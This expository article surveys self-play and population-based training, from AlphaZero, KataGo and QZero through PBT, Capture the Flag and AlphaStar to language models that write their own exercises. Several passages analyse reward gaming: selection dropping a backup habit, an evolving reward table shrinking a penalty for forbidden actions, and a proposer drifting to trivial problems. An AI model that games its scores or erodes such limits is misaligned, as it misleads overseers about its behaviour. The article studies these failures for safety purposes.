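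The match therefore shows that self-play can reach superhuman strength without a promotion test, but not whether AlphaZero would have learned faster or slower with one. The success was probably not luck, since *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that repeated training runs reached similar strength.

An ablation, an experiment that removes one component and leaves the rest unchanged, would answer the question more directly. Wu ran a series of ablations on KataGo, each lasting about two days. Removing the network's extra task of predicting the final score and who would own each point on the board lowered KataGo's strength by 190 Elo points, and removing the task of predicting the opponent's reply lowered it by 74. But every run kept the promotion test, so the experiments don't measure its value. Measuring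 it would require several pairs of runs that differ only in whether they use the test, because even runs with the same settings can end up at different strengths. Both runs in a pair would need the same total computing power, counting what the promotion matches use.

AlphaZero may have managed without the test because other parts of its training limited the harm a bad network could do. AlphaGo Zero drew its training positions from the latest 500,000 games, and AlphaZero presumably did the same, since it kept its predecessor's settings unless the paper says otherwise. One bad network would contribute only a small part of that pool before further training replaced it. The search would correct some of its bad moves, and the rules would still determine the winner of every game correctly. These protections would be weaker if the system also had to judge its own results.

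### The match against Stockfish

AlphaZero's most famous result in 2017 was a 100-game chess match against Stockfish, a leading program built on human knowledge and very fast search. AlphaZero won 28 games (25 of them as White), drew 72 and lost none. In shogi, or Japanese chess, it beat the champion program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses.

Critics argued that the conditions were unfair to Stockfish. Each side had one minute for every move, so Stockfish couldn't save time on easy moves and spend it on difficult ones. It ran 64 search threads but had only 1 gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already analysed, and it played without a book of prepared openings. VentureBeat also pointed out that the reported results had not yet been peer reviewed.

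A year later, the peer-reviewed paper in *Science* described a new match of 1,000 games. Each player had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as it had in the computer chess championship it won in 2016. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. Silver and colleagues also tested it against a newer version of Stockfish, against a version with a strong opening book, and from the championship's opening positions, and it won every match.

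The critics were partly right about the size of AlphaZero's advantage. With a draw counted as half a win, it scored 64% in the first match and about 57% in the second, or leads of about 100 and 52 Elo points. The longer thinking time in the second match may explain some of the difference, since strong chess players draw more often when they have more time. The hardware was never fully comparable, because AlphaZero used four of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), specialised chips that Stockfish cannot use. Still, AlphaZero won even with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, so the criticism did not overturn the claim that self-play had produced the stronger chess player.

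### Strength and computing power

AlphaZero used 5,000 TPUs to play training games, for about 9 hours in chess and 12 in shogi. Reports that it overtook Stockfish after four hours of training can therefore give the wrong idea of how much computation was involved. If all the TPUs ran throughout, the chess training took about 5 processor-years. For Go, the preprint gives 34 hours of training but the *Science* paper gives 13 days, which works out to about 19 or 178 processor-years, not counting the chips that updated the network.

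Later programs needed much less computation. Wu estimates that ELF OpenGo used about 74 GPU-years. KataGo overtook it after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs, or about 1.4 GPU-years. One of the main improvements was to run a full search on only a quarter of the moves and a quick search on the rest. The quick searches let KataGo finish more games and learn from more results, while the full searches still provided good targets for the move probabilities.

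KataGo's progress also shows roughly how strength grows with training. Wu trained four successively larger networks and measured the best of each size on a scale where ELF OpenGo rates about 0.

| Days of training | Games played in total | Elo relative to ELF OpenGo | Approximate level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.4 million | −1,276 | strong or top amateur |
| 1.75 | 1.0 million | −850 | strong professional |
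| 7.5 | 2.5 million | −329 | superhuman |
| 19 | 4.2 million | +76 | superhuman |

From one row to the next, each doubling of the training time added about 250 to 350 points, a fairly steady gain, though progress per day slowed considerably. This is a rough pattern from one training run. The networks grew along the way, Wu added GPUs after the second day, and a lower learning rate near the end probably made the last network somewhat stronger. The ratings also come from matches against other Go programs that had learned in much the same way, so they don't predict how KataGo would do against an opponent that plays very differently.

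### QZero: self-play without search

AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and KataGo need search to give the network better moves to imitate. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, 2026) investigates whether a program can learn Go without it. The program, QZero, has a single network that estimates a value Q for each of the 362 possible moves, including a pass. During training, it chooses legal moves at random, favoring those with higher values. With the paper's setting, a move whose value is 0.1 higher than another's is about 3.4 times as likely to be chosen.

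QZero learns mostly from its own later estimates. To set the target value for a move, it averages its ratings of the opponent's options in the next position, weighting each by how likely it would be to play that option. It then reverses the sign, because whatever is good for the opponent is bad for the player who just moved. A further term encourages varied play. The target comes directly from the rules only at the end of a game. TD-Gammon learned backgammon in a similar way.

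Liu and Wang first tried to start this process from random weights. In all three attempts, the network soon gave every move the same value and never recovered. The training loss remained low because the network's predictions matched the targets it had generated, even though those values were meaningless. Samuel had foreseen the same problem in checkers. When Liu and Wang first trained the network on the actual results of finished games, all three attempts succeeded. Three runs of each kind is a small sample, but the contrast is clear. The failed runs show that a low loss does not prove a system is learning when it supplies its own targets.

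After five months of training on seven GPUs, QZero reached the rank of 5 dan on an online Go platform, which Liu and Wang estimate at 2,000 to 2,100 Elo. They call this comparable to AlphaGo, referring to AlphaGo's network playing without search, which was rated about 2,200. With search, the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015 was rated 3,144, and top professionals are rated about 3,600 to 3,800. QZero therefore plays at the level of a strong amateur and is far from superhuman.

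QZero's training took nearly 3 GPU-years, about twice as many as KataGo's, although KataGo had faster GPUs. KataGo also plays with search, which makes it much stronger in a match. QZero's results show that search isn't essential for learning to play Go well, but they aren't evidence that learning without it is more efficient, and Liu and Wang leave that question open.

QZero has no promotion test, and the latest network always plays the training games. Past versions are used only to monitor progress. Each one plays the latest network from time to time, and the program records its last 10 results. Liu and Wang found that the total of these scores was still rising almost linearly after five months. Unlike a match against the immediate predecessor, this comparison could reveal that a new network had begun to lose to a much older one. But the training loop doesn't use this information, so people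 would have to notice the problem and intervene.

### The advantage of an exact rule for winning

Go, chess and shogi suit self-play unusually well because their rules define success exactly. A computer can determine the winner of a finished game with very little computation, so a program can learn from millions of results without human judges. AlphaGo Zero also uses the rules during its search to work out the exact consequences of every move it considers. Most tasks outside games have no exact simulator, and people often disagree about whether the result was good.

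To save time, AlphaGo Zero resigned games when it estimated that they were lost, so its estimate replaced the actual result. To check these estimates against true results, DeepMind had it play 10% of its games to the end regardless. DeepMind used those games to set the resignation threshold so that fewer than 5% of resigned games were ones AlphaGo Zero could have won. KataGo avoids the problem by playing every training game to the end, with quicker searches once the result is nearly certain.

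Even in Go, a win-loss score can leave out something people want. A program that learns only from wins and losses is rewarded equally for winning by half a point and by 50 points. Liu and Wang note that earlier Go programs, unlike human players, often stopped fighting for points near the end of a game once the result was hard to change. No promotion test based on wins could have corrected this, however strict, because a careless move that leaves the winner unchanged doesn't count against a candidate.

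The remedy was to change the reward. In QZero, a win by half a point earns a reward of about 5.4, and a win by 50.5 points earns about 8.4. KataGo also gives some weight to the margin, which makes it more useful to people analysing their games. These corrections were easy because Go is already scored in points. Many of the limits that people want an AI system to respect, such as asking before it deletes a file, have no comparable score.

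## Population experiments: copying the winners, and leagues of opponents

AlphaGo Zero's promotion test compares one candidate with one incumbent, and a candidate that fails keeps training. Population-based training instead ranks dozens of learners against one another while they train, and those at the bottom lose everything they have learned. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method as a way of choosing hyperparameters, the settings, such as the learning rate, that training doesn't adjust by itself.

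### One worker's cycle

The simplest automatic way to choose hyperparameters is random search, which trains many networks in parallel, each with its own random settings, and keeps the best one. It takes no longer than a single training run, but much of the computation goes into networks with poor settings. Population-based training (PBT) starts in the same way, with a population of networks called workers. Each worker then repeats a cycle of five operations: step, eval, ready, exploit and explore.

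Step updates the weights once, using the worker's current hyperparameters. Eval measures performance, for example by averaging the rewards from the last 10 games. Ready checks whether the worker has trained long enough since its last change, which in the game experiments took between 1 and 10 million actions. If it has, exploit determines whether the worker should replace its weights and hyperparameters with those of a better worker. After a copy, explore alters the new hyperparameters, and training continues.

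One form of the exploit step is truncation selection, in which any worker ranked in the bottom 20% copies a random worker from the top 20%. The explore step then multiplies each copied hyperparameter, such as the learning rate, by either 0.8 or 1.2, chosen at random separately for each one.

In a more cautious form of exploit, a worker picks one other worker at random and copies it only if the other's last 10 results are better by a statistical test. Like AlphaGo Zero's 55% rule, this makes it less likely that a worker is chosen because of luck. PBT doesn't need a central program, since each worker can read the others' scores and weights from shared storage.

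### One score for training, another for selection

Training by small updates needs an objective that shows which way to change each weight. The measure that designers care about often can't show this. Translation researchers, for instance, use the BLEU score, which measures how closely a translation's wording matches human translations, but they normally train on a different objective. Selection needs only a number for each network, so PBT can train on one score and select on another, though Jaderberg and colleagues say the two should be correlated. *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026), a mathematical model of PBT, also separates the loss used for training from the fitness used for selection.

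A small example in the 2017 paper shows what this can achieve. The goal is to maximise

Q = 1.2 − (a² + b²),

which has its highest value, 1.2, when a and b are both zero. The workers can't train on Q. They train on a surrogate,

1.2 − (h₁a² + h₂b²),

where h₁ and h₂ are hyperparameters. There are two workers, both starting from a = b = 0.9, where Q is −0.42. Worker A has h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0, so its training reduces a and ignores b. Worker B has the opposite settings.

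If the workers train separately, A ends with a = 0 and b = 0.9. Its surrogate score is a perfect 1.2, but Q is only 0.39. B ends with the two values swapped and the same low Q.

Now suppose that the weaker worker copies the stronger one's position after every four updates and, for simplicity, that four updates halve the number a worker is trained to reduce. After the first four, A is at (0.45, 0.9) and B is at (0.9, 0.45). Both have a Q of about 0.19, so suppose B breaks the tie by copying A's position while keeping roughly its own direction of training. Four updates later, B is at (0.45, 0.45) with a Q of 0.80, while A's Q is only 0.34. A then copies B's position and halves a, which raises its Q to 0.95. Through repeated copying, the pair's Q approaches 1.2, although neither worker's training objective contained the whole goal. In the paper's run, most of the improvement came from copying,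 and the random changes to the hyperparameters added only a little.

Selection can therefore correct a training objective that leaves something out, if the selection score includes it. This is easy in the example because Q is the goal by definition, but in practice Q is also a proxy. BLEU, for example, doesn't measure any aspect of a translation's accuracy that the reference translations don't test.

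### How much PBT gained

Jaderberg and colleagues tested PBT on three sets of games, English-to-German translation, and image generation. In the games, they compared it with random search, giving both methods the same number of workers and training steps.

| Task | Workers | Without PBT | With PBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Lab, 15 levels of a 3D world | 40 | 93% of human performance | 106% |
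| Atari, 4 games | 80 | 147% of human performance | 181% |
| StarCraft II, 6 mini-games | 30 | 36% of human performance | 39% |
| Translation, BLEU on the test set | 32 | 22.30 | 22.65 |
| Image generation, Inception score | 45 | 6.45 | 6.89 |

PBT's effect varied across the 15 DeepMind Lab levels. It did better on 12, the same on one and slightly worse on two. Some of the largest gains came in mazes. In one maze where the agent had to remember where a goal was, PBT gradually lengthened the stretch of experience each update covered, which helped the agent learn to use its memory.

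Translation was a harder test, because the baseline's settings came from extensive hand tuning and automated search. PBT still did slightly better. It also found a learning-rate schedule close to the experts' own, with a jump early in training followed by a long decline. For image generation, the baseline was the best of many hand-designed schedules.

Selecting networks by a score can favour ones that do well on that score but less well on other measures. The Inception score uses a classifier, a network that recognises objects, to rate how recognisable and varied a set of generated images is. Jaderberg and colleagues selected with one classifier and reported results from another, to avoid overfitting the final measure. The score rose by 0.41 on the classifier used for selection and by 0.44 on the other, so the gain carried over completely. In translation, the score rose by 0.52 on the texts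 used for selection (from 23.71 to 24.23) but by 0.35 on the test texts, so about a third of the apparent improvement didn't carry over.

Checking results with a second scorer is a simple precaution that would also be useful when the first score measures safety. It only catches errors that the two scorers don't share. If two classifiers both gave high scores to sharp but impossible images, both would record those images as an improvement.

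### What happens without parts of the method

PBT needs a fairly large population. With 10 workers on Ms. Pac-Man, one of the four Atari games, it scored 5,509, slightly less than random search's 5,635. It was 8% ahead with 20 workers, 32% ahead with 40, and 38% ahead with 80. Jaderberg and colleagues conclude that 20 to 40 workers are enough for consistent gains. A smaller population can lose its variety before it finds a good solution.

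They also tested copying weights and copying hyperparameters separately. On four DeepMind Lab levels with 20 workers, complete PBT beat random search on all four, copying only the weights beat it on two, and copying only the hyperparameters beat it on one. Copying weights helps partly because, when one worker happens to find a reward that the others missed, they benefit from it too.

The researchers also ran a whole training run with PBT's final hyperparameters, unchanged throughout, and the result was worse than with PBT itself. Much of the method's value therefore comes from changing the settings during training, which random search with fixed settings can't do.

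### One surviving ancestor

Jaderberg and colleagues drew family trees for their Atari and image-generation populations. In each, every network alive at the end descended from a single starting network. This is expected, because each copy has one parent and no new founders enter the population, so founding lines that die out are never replaced.

Any behavior of the surviving lineage will therefore spread to the whole population unless later training changes it, even if it didn't contribute to the lineage's success.

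The Price equation shows how fast selection moves such a trait. Under 20% truncation, each worker in the bottom fifth leaves no copies, each in the middle three fifths leaves one, and those in the top fifth leave two on average. The expected change from selection is therefore

0.2 × (mean trait in the top fifth − mean trait in the bottom fifth).

If the top fifth average 0.80 on a safety test and the bottom fifth average 0.90, one round of copying lowers the population's mean by 0.02. If the two groups are equally safe, the expected change is zero, even if the middle of the population is much safer or less safe than either. A developer who records both scores can calculate this change at every round without additional training. The 2017 experiments didn't measure a safety trait, so they leave the size and sign of the gap unknown.

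### When selection favours quick gains

PBT ranks workers by their current performance, so it can eliminate the ones that would have done best later. The learning rate is the clearest example. A high rate lets a network keep making large changes, but it also keeps the weights unsettled, so lowering it usually raises accuracy immediately. Suppose one network has a high rate and 60% accuracy, and another just jumped to 65% when its rate was lowered. PBT copies the second over the first. If the first would have finished at 76% and the second will stall at 71%, the copy was a mistake, but no one could tell from the current scores.

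*Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (Dalibard and Jaderberg, 2021) reports this pattern on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. A well-known hand-tuned schedule keeps the learning rate high for the first 30 passes through the data, then cuts it to a tenth. PBT, with 50 workers, lowered the rate almost from the start. Networks trained from scratch on the schedules PBT found reached 71.7% accuracy on the test images, compared with 76.6% for the hand-tuned schedule.

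The remedy, FIRE PBT, divides the population into groups. In one group, it still selects networks by current accuracy. In the others, it selects them by how quickly they improve when a separate worker, called an evaluator, copies them and continues training with the next group's settings. FIRE PBT assumes that if two networks reach 60% accuracy under similar settings, the one that then improves faster will finish with higher accuracy. When an evaluator's network clearly outperforms its counterpart in the next group, that group copies the evaluator's weights. FIRE PBT's schedules reached 76.5% accuracy, practically the same as the hand-tuned one.

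Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, showed how much greediness hurts performance over long runs. They trained simulated robots to move, using 32 agents and a round of selection every million steps. The table gives the best agent's typical score over seven repeats, after 50 million steps and after a billion.

| Robot | Random search, 50 million | PBT, 50 million | Random search, 1 billion | PBT, 1 billion |
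|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 17,713 | 16,171 |
| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,498 | 2,519 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 9,050 | 7,900 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,503 | 5,143 |
| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 7,005 | 3,870 |

After a billion steps, PBT was behind random search on four of the five robots. One of these was Walker2D, where PBT had been ahead at 50 million steps. It made almost no progress after that, while random search doubled its score.

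Doulazmi and colleagues distinguish two ways this happens. In the first, the population settles on low learning rates and can no longer escape a mediocre solution, such as a humanoid that runs on one leg. In the second, repeated copying makes all the agents alike. To separate the two, the researchers gave every agent the same fixed hyperparameters, so that agents could copy only weights. PBT still did worse than independent training on some robots, which shows that copying weights alone can do harm.

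The paper's method runs four groups of eight agents, which undergo selection every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps respectively. If an agent from a slower group outperforms one in a faster group, the faster group copies both its weights and its hyperparameters. When a faster group's agent does better, the slower group copies only its weights, so the faster group's short-sighted hyperparameters can't spread. This method beat both PBT and random search on all five robots and scored 9,545 on Walker2D.

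The same short-sightedness could remove careful habits. Suppose 40 agents manage files and 20 of them make backups. Making backups lowers an agent's score by 2% in every round. An agent without them has a 1 in 25 chance per round of an accident that lowers its score by 80%, an average loss of 3.2%, so backups are worth making. But in any one round, about 19 of the 20 careless agents avoid an accident and outrank every careful one. If the agents are otherwise equally good, the bottom eight will be mostly careful agents and the top eight will all be careless. One round of truncation cuts the number of agents that make backups from 20 to about 13. Truncation depends only on rank, so the size of the rare losses makes no difference.

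If selection instead happened after 25 rounds and used the average score, about 64% of the careless agents would have had at least one accident and would rank below the careful ones. Longer intervals between selections can therefore protect a habit whose benefits come late, but not one whose benefits never affect the score, such as preventing harm to somebody else.

### PBT in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use and develop PBT, mostly in reinforcement learning. Doulazmi and colleagues describe it as popular among practitioners in that field, and their examples include Atari games in 2020, simulated humanoid football in 2022 and a self-play project, *Robust autonomy emerges from self-play*, in 2025. There seems to be no published count of training runs that use it. PopuLoRA extends the idea of a population to language models that set their own problems.

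Choosing the interval between selections remains difficult. Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025), in *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts*, compared PBT and four of its variants on eight tasks, with only eight networks in each population. The variants did best with long intervals on the humanoid and short ones on the hopper. FIRE PBT came last overall, probably because its groups were too small. The paper's new method starts with intervals of 1% of the training budget. Whenever progress stalls, it doubles the interval and restarts from partly randomised weights. It beat all the others when they used untuned intervals, and all but one when they used the best interval for each task.

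The computation these methods require limits where developers can use them. Eight networks need eight times the computation of one, and a 50-worker ImageNet experiment by Dalibard and Jaderberg took 200 processor-days. This much computation is practical for small networks but a serious obstacle for the largest language models, for which even one training run is expensive. Chebykin and colleagues leave tests on the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, to future work.

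### Capture the Flag: a population that evolves its own rewards

In the experiments described so far, the learners didn't need to play each other. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, combined PBT with games among the learners. They trained 30 agents on a version of Capture the Flag in the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two try to capture each other's flags on a randomly generated map, and a player can "tag" an opponent to send them back to base. The agents saw only the pixels on the screen and the points the game awarded.

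A win or loss after five minutes and thousands of actions gives an agent very little information about which actions mattered. A baseline agent trained by self-play on the result alone learned nothing. Each agent therefore had its own internal reward, a table with a value for each of 13 events, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. Reinforcement learning trained each agent to maximise its internal reward, and PBT selected agents by their estimated chance of winning.

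From time to time, the program compared each agent with another drawn at random, using their Elo ratings to estimate how often a team made up only of one would beat a team made up only of the other. If one team was expected to win at least 70% of games, the weaker agent copied the stronger one's weights, hyperparameters and reward table. A team's rating is the sum of its members' ratings, so a lead of about 74 points per player was enough to reach that threshold. Each inherited value then had a 5% chance of rising or falling by 20%, and the agent played 1,000 games before it could change again.

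The rewards changed a great deal during the 450,000 training games. Early on, agents placed a high value on picking up the opposing flag. Later, that value fell, while the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for letting them capture a flag both doubled. Behaviour changed as well. Midway through training, agents often followed their teammates around. They later mostly stopped, and towards the end they defended their own base more.

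The final agents were better than strong human players. In a tournament with 40 people, a pair of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans. The agents had some physical advantages. They responded to a newly visible opponent in 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for humans, and 80% of their tags hit, compared with 48% for humans. Agents whose accuracy was lowered to the human level still won more often than humans did.

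Two professional games testers then looked for weaknesses. On one fixed map, they could win consistently after six hours of practice by learning the agents' usual routes and avoiding them. When the map changed every game, they won only 25% of games after twelve hours. The agents were therefore predictable on a given map, although training against 30 varied players had made them hard to exploit in general.

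The evolving reward table matters for safety because it undermines one of the obvious places to put a limit. Suppose a designer adds a penalty for some forbidden action to the internal reward, and the action slightly helps a team win. Agents that inherit a smaller penalty will break the rule more often, win more, and leave more copies. Ten successive cuts of 20% leave about 11% of the original penalty. The designer could exclude the penalty from the values that PBT may alter, as Samuel did when he fixed the piece term in his checkers program, or could include the limit in the score used for selection. (Other researchers have used PBT to bring out incentives that ordinary training leaves hidden.)

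### OpenAI Five and AlphaStar: keeping old opponents

PBT discards losing networks, but in a cyclic game a discarded player may be the only one that beats the current best. Two projects from 2019 kept old players as opponents. Berner and colleagues report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that OpenAI Five, a program for the five-a-side video game Dota 2, played about 80% of its training games against its current self and 20% against past versions. It played less and less often against past versions that it beat easily. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions.

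DeepMind trained AlphaStar in a league of opponents because StarCraft II has many strategies that beat one another in cycles. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals and colleagues describe three kinds of player in this league. Main agents try to beat everyone. Main exploiters play against the main agents to find their weaknesses, and league exploiters look for strategies that defeat the league as a whole. The league regularly stores frozen copies of all three as opponents. Exploiters periodically restart from a network trained on human games so that they find new lines of attack.

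Main agents played 35% of their games against themselves and 50% against past players from the whole league. The other 15% were against main exploiters and old main agents that they could no longer beat. To choose among past players, the program gave each one a weight of

(1 − x)ᵖ,

where x is the learner's chance of beating that player and p determines how strongly the choice favours difficult opponents. With p = 2 and three opponents whom the learner beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, the weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64. The learner would meet them in about 1%, 28% and 71% of these games. An opponent it always beats drops out, but returns if the learner forgets how to beat it. This guards against the cycles that promotion matches miss.

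An exploiter earns its reward by winning, so it finds weaknesses that make the main agent lose but not bad habits that have no effect on the result. The same design could help with safety if an exploiter earned its reward by getting the main agent to break a limit, but someone would first have to define the limit clearly enough to score whether the agent broke it.

AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level with all three of the game's races and ranked above 99.8% of active human players. In the ablations, adding exploiters made the league as a whole harder to beat. Agents trained by self-play alone had Elo ratings close to those of agents that also faced past players, but lost more often to their own earlier versions.

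## Language models that set their own problems: measured gains and limits

In every game described so far, the rules supply the positions and determine the winner. A language model that practises mathematics or programming on its own needs another source of new problems and another way to tell right answers from wrong ones. Most methods use a proposer, which writes problems, and a solver, which answers them. The same model can play both roles, or two copies can take one each.

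A verifier is a program that checks an answer independently of the model, such as a proof checker or a code executor. A reward based on this kind of outside check is called grounded, while an intrinsic reward is based on the model's confidence or the agreement among its own answers. Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 ten times and gets 398 six times. The correct answer is 408, so checking with a calculator would show that those six are wrong, but an intrinsic reward for agreeing with the majority would train the model to answer 398.

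The guarantees for two-player zero-sum games don't apply here either. A proposer rewarded only for the solver's failures could set impossible problems, so designers give it a more complicated reward, and the two players' rewards no longer add up to zero.

### Two methods from 2024

Earlier methods took some of their material from people. SPIN (self-play fine-tuning) trains a model to prefer the reference answers in an existing dataset to its own answers to the same prompts. The improved model then writes new answers for the next round. As these get closer to the reference answers, the difference that drives training disappears, so the dataset limits how much the model can improve.

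*Self-Rewarding Language Models* used no reference answers. The model writes several answers to each prompt, scores them itself, and trains to prefer the highest-scoring one to the lowest. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) point out in *J-Zero* that this can reinforce the model's biases as a judge. For instance, a model that overrates long answers would train itself to write longer ones.

### How Absolute Zero works

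Absolute Zero, which Zhao, Wu and colleagues published in 2025, needs no collection of problems. A single model writes its own programming exercises and solves them, and a code executor checks the results. Each exercise involves a short program, an input and an output, and the solver has to work out one of the three. If the program doubles a number and adds 1, the solver might have to predict the output for 3, find an input that gives 7, or write a program that turns 3 into 7 and 5 into 11.

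The model first acts as proposer and writes an exercise. The executor runs the program and rejects it if it crashes or gives different results on repeated runs. The same model then attempts the exercise several times, and the rewards for both roles update the same weights. The proposer's reward is

- −1 if the exercise is invalid,
- 0 if none of the solver's attempts succeeds,
- 1 − s otherwise, where s is the share of attempts that succeed.

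*PopuLoRA* (Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026) re-ran this method with eight attempts per exercise. The proposer receives a reward of 0.25 for an exercise that the solver gets right six times out of eight, and 0.875 for one that the solver gets right only once. The solver receives 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 for an answer in the wrong format.

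These rules favour a particular level of difficulty. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the proposer's expected reward for a valid exercise is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸.

The first term is the average failure rate, and the second removes the cases where all eight attempts fail. The reward is highest, at about 0.65, when the solver's success rate p is about 0.26. It is about 0.50 for an exercise that the solver gets right half the time, and only about 0.29 for one with a 5% success rate, because the solver usually fails all eight attempts.

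Zhao and colleagues reported that a coding model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights) gained about 5 points in programming and 15 in mathematics, although all its training exercises were about code. A re-run started from the same model but trained only a small set of added weights, for 200 steps instead of 300. Its average score rose from 53.9 to 54.5 in programming and from 32.3 to 37.1 on a set of maths tests slightly different from the original.

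### Why the problems became trivial

In the re-run, the solver soon got almost every exercise right because they had become very easy. By step 100, some of the proposer's programs only multiplied a number by 3.

A proposer can earn more from trivial exercises than from harder ones, because it loses a full point for each invalid exercise. It earns 0 for an exercise that the solver always gets right. Suppose it writes harder exercises instead, 30% of them are invalid, and the solver gets the valid ones right 80% of the time. The proposer's average reward is then 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.16.

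The penalty can't be the whole explanation, because Creus Castanyer and colleagues also trained separate proposers under the same rules, and those proposers' exercises became more complex over time. The researchers attribute the collapse to using one network for both roles, because the network that writes the exercises also solves them, which determines how difficult they appear.

### PopuLoRA: four teachers and four students

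PopuLoRA gives the two roles to separate learners and adds population-based training. It has four proposers, called teachers, and four solvers, called students. To save memory, each learner is a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a shared 7-billion-parameter model whose own weights never change. Each adapter takes up tens of megabytes, compared with tens of gigabytes for the shared model.

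At every step, the program pairs each teacher with a student, favouring evenly matched pairs. Each teacher writes 72 exercises, the executor discards the invalid ones, and the student attempts each remaining one eight times. The teacher's reward follows Absolute Zero's formula, but s is now the matched student's success rate, so the reward for a valid exercise that the student solves at least once equals the student's failure rate.

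Every ten steps, the program replaces the lowest-rated quarter of each group (one teacher and one student) with altered copies of a highly rated adapter, or mixtures of two. In separate tests, adapters made this way needed 10 to 20 training steps to catch up with their parents, so the next round of replacement may come before some have caught up.

The population averaged 27.0 on LiveCodeBench, a test based on programming contests, compared with 17.3 for the single Absolute Zero learner. It averaged 38.2 across seven maths tests, compared with 34.1. These figures come from the paper's main text, and the detailed results in its appendix, which include a version with only one teacher and one student, differ somewhat.

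| Learner | LiveCodeBench | Programming average | Maths average | All ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14.3 | 53.9 | 32.3 | 38.8 |
| Absolute Zero re-run | 16.5 | 54.5 | 37.1 | 42.3 |
| Single pair: teacher | 16.6 | 56.4 | 39.9 | 44.9 |
| Single pair: student | 17.3 | 57.1 | 40.4 | 45.4 |
| Population: mean of four teachers | 27.1 | 58.8 | 39.0 | 44.9 |
| Population: mean of four students | 27.4 | 58.9 | 39.8 | 45.5 |

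In the detailed results, the population scored lower than the re-run on AIME 2024 and GSM8K, although the paper claims it did better on every test. Its maths advantage of about 2 points is also smaller than the re-run's own spread of 4 points. A single pair did at least as well in maths, so separating the two roles is enough to explain that gain. On LiveCodeBench, however, the population gained more than 10 points over the re-run, while the single pair gained almost nothing.

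Creus Castanyer and colleagues matched computation per adapter, so the population's eight adapters received 1,600 rounds of updates in total, compared with 200 for the single learner. Because the adapters shared a base model, the population's run took only 80 hours, compared with 61 for the single learner. The experiment shows that an adapter trained in a population ends up better, on average, than one trained alone for the same number of steps, but it didn't test whether a population is the best use of eight times as many updates. That would require comparing the population with a single learner trained for 1,600 steps, or with four separate pairs.

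PopuLoRA trained its adapters without the usual penalty for drifting away from the original model's behaviour, and tested them only on programming and mathematics. Any change in other behaviour that spread through copying would have gone unnoticed.

### Majority votes, language games and documents

Other methods get their problems and rewards from different sources. R-Zero (2025) trains two copies of a model, a proposer and a solver, without a verifier. The solver answers each question several times, and the most common answer counts as correct. SPIRAL (2025) needs no proposer, because the model plays both sides of noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker called Kuhn poker, and a negotiation game. One side may have an advantage, such as moving first, so SPIRAL accounts for each player's role when it scores a result. In SPICE (2025), the proposer reads a document and writes a question about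 it, which the solver must answer without seeing the document.

| Method | Source of problems | Source of reward | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | the model | code executor | covers only what a program can check |
| R-Zero | a copy of the model | majority vote | can reward a popular mistake |
| SPIRAL | fixed games | rules of the game | skills must carry over from small games |
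| SPICE | documents | questions based on the documents | depends on the quality of the collection |

The documents in SPICE give the proposer information that the solver lacks. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) write in *SPADE* that a model without such a source can't set challenges beyond its own knowledge and tends to amplify its own errors.

R-Zero's results are the easiest to check because two later projects, J-Zero and *G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), re-ran it on the same 8-billion-parameter model. G-Zero's lead author also led the work on R-Zero. The table shows scores before and after R-Zero training. The AIME tests consist of competition mathematics, IFEval measures how well a model follows precise instructions, and AlpacaEval covers open-ended requests.

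| Test | J-Zero's re-run | G-Zero's re-run |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 10.5 → 14.0 | 10.4 → 14.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.0 → 12.3 | 7.2 → 13.3 |
| IFEval, strictest measure | 46.4 → 50.5 | 43.1 → 37.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 12.9 → 18.4 | 8.9 → 8.0 |

In both re-runs, the model improved at mathematics, which R-Zero rewards. Its ability to follow instructions, which R-Zero doesn't reward, improved in one re-run and declined in the other. Chu and colleagues stopped each method at its best point, which may have hidden a later decline. These conflicting results show that one training run is not enough to establish what happens to a property the score doesn't measure.

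### Tasks without a ready-made verifier

No program can tell whether advice is wise or a story is good. Huang and colleagues designed G-Zero for requests of this kind. Its proposer writes a request q and a hint h. The solver first answers without the hint, and the program then measures how much less likely that answer would be with the hint:

δ = (1/T) × Σₜ [log P(aₜ | q) − log P(aₜ | q, h)], summed over t = 1 to T.

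Here a₁ to a_T are the words, or pieces of words, in the unaided answer, and each probability also depends on the preceding words. If the hint makes every word 10% less likely, δ is about 0.105. The proposer earns δ minus penalties for long hints and repeated requests. The solver then writes a second answer using the hint and trains to prefer it to the first.

G-Zero assumes that the hint improves the answer, but δ measures only how much the answer changes. A hint to write in rhyme, for example, could transform a letter of complaint and make it worse. Huang and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the method approaches the best policy if the proposer explores widely enough and filtering keeps wrongly labelled pairs rare. In practice, the filter keeps the half of pairs with the smallest δ. The gains after two rounds were small: the average over seven measures rose from 33.95 to 35.43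 for one model and from 42.77 to 43.90 for another.

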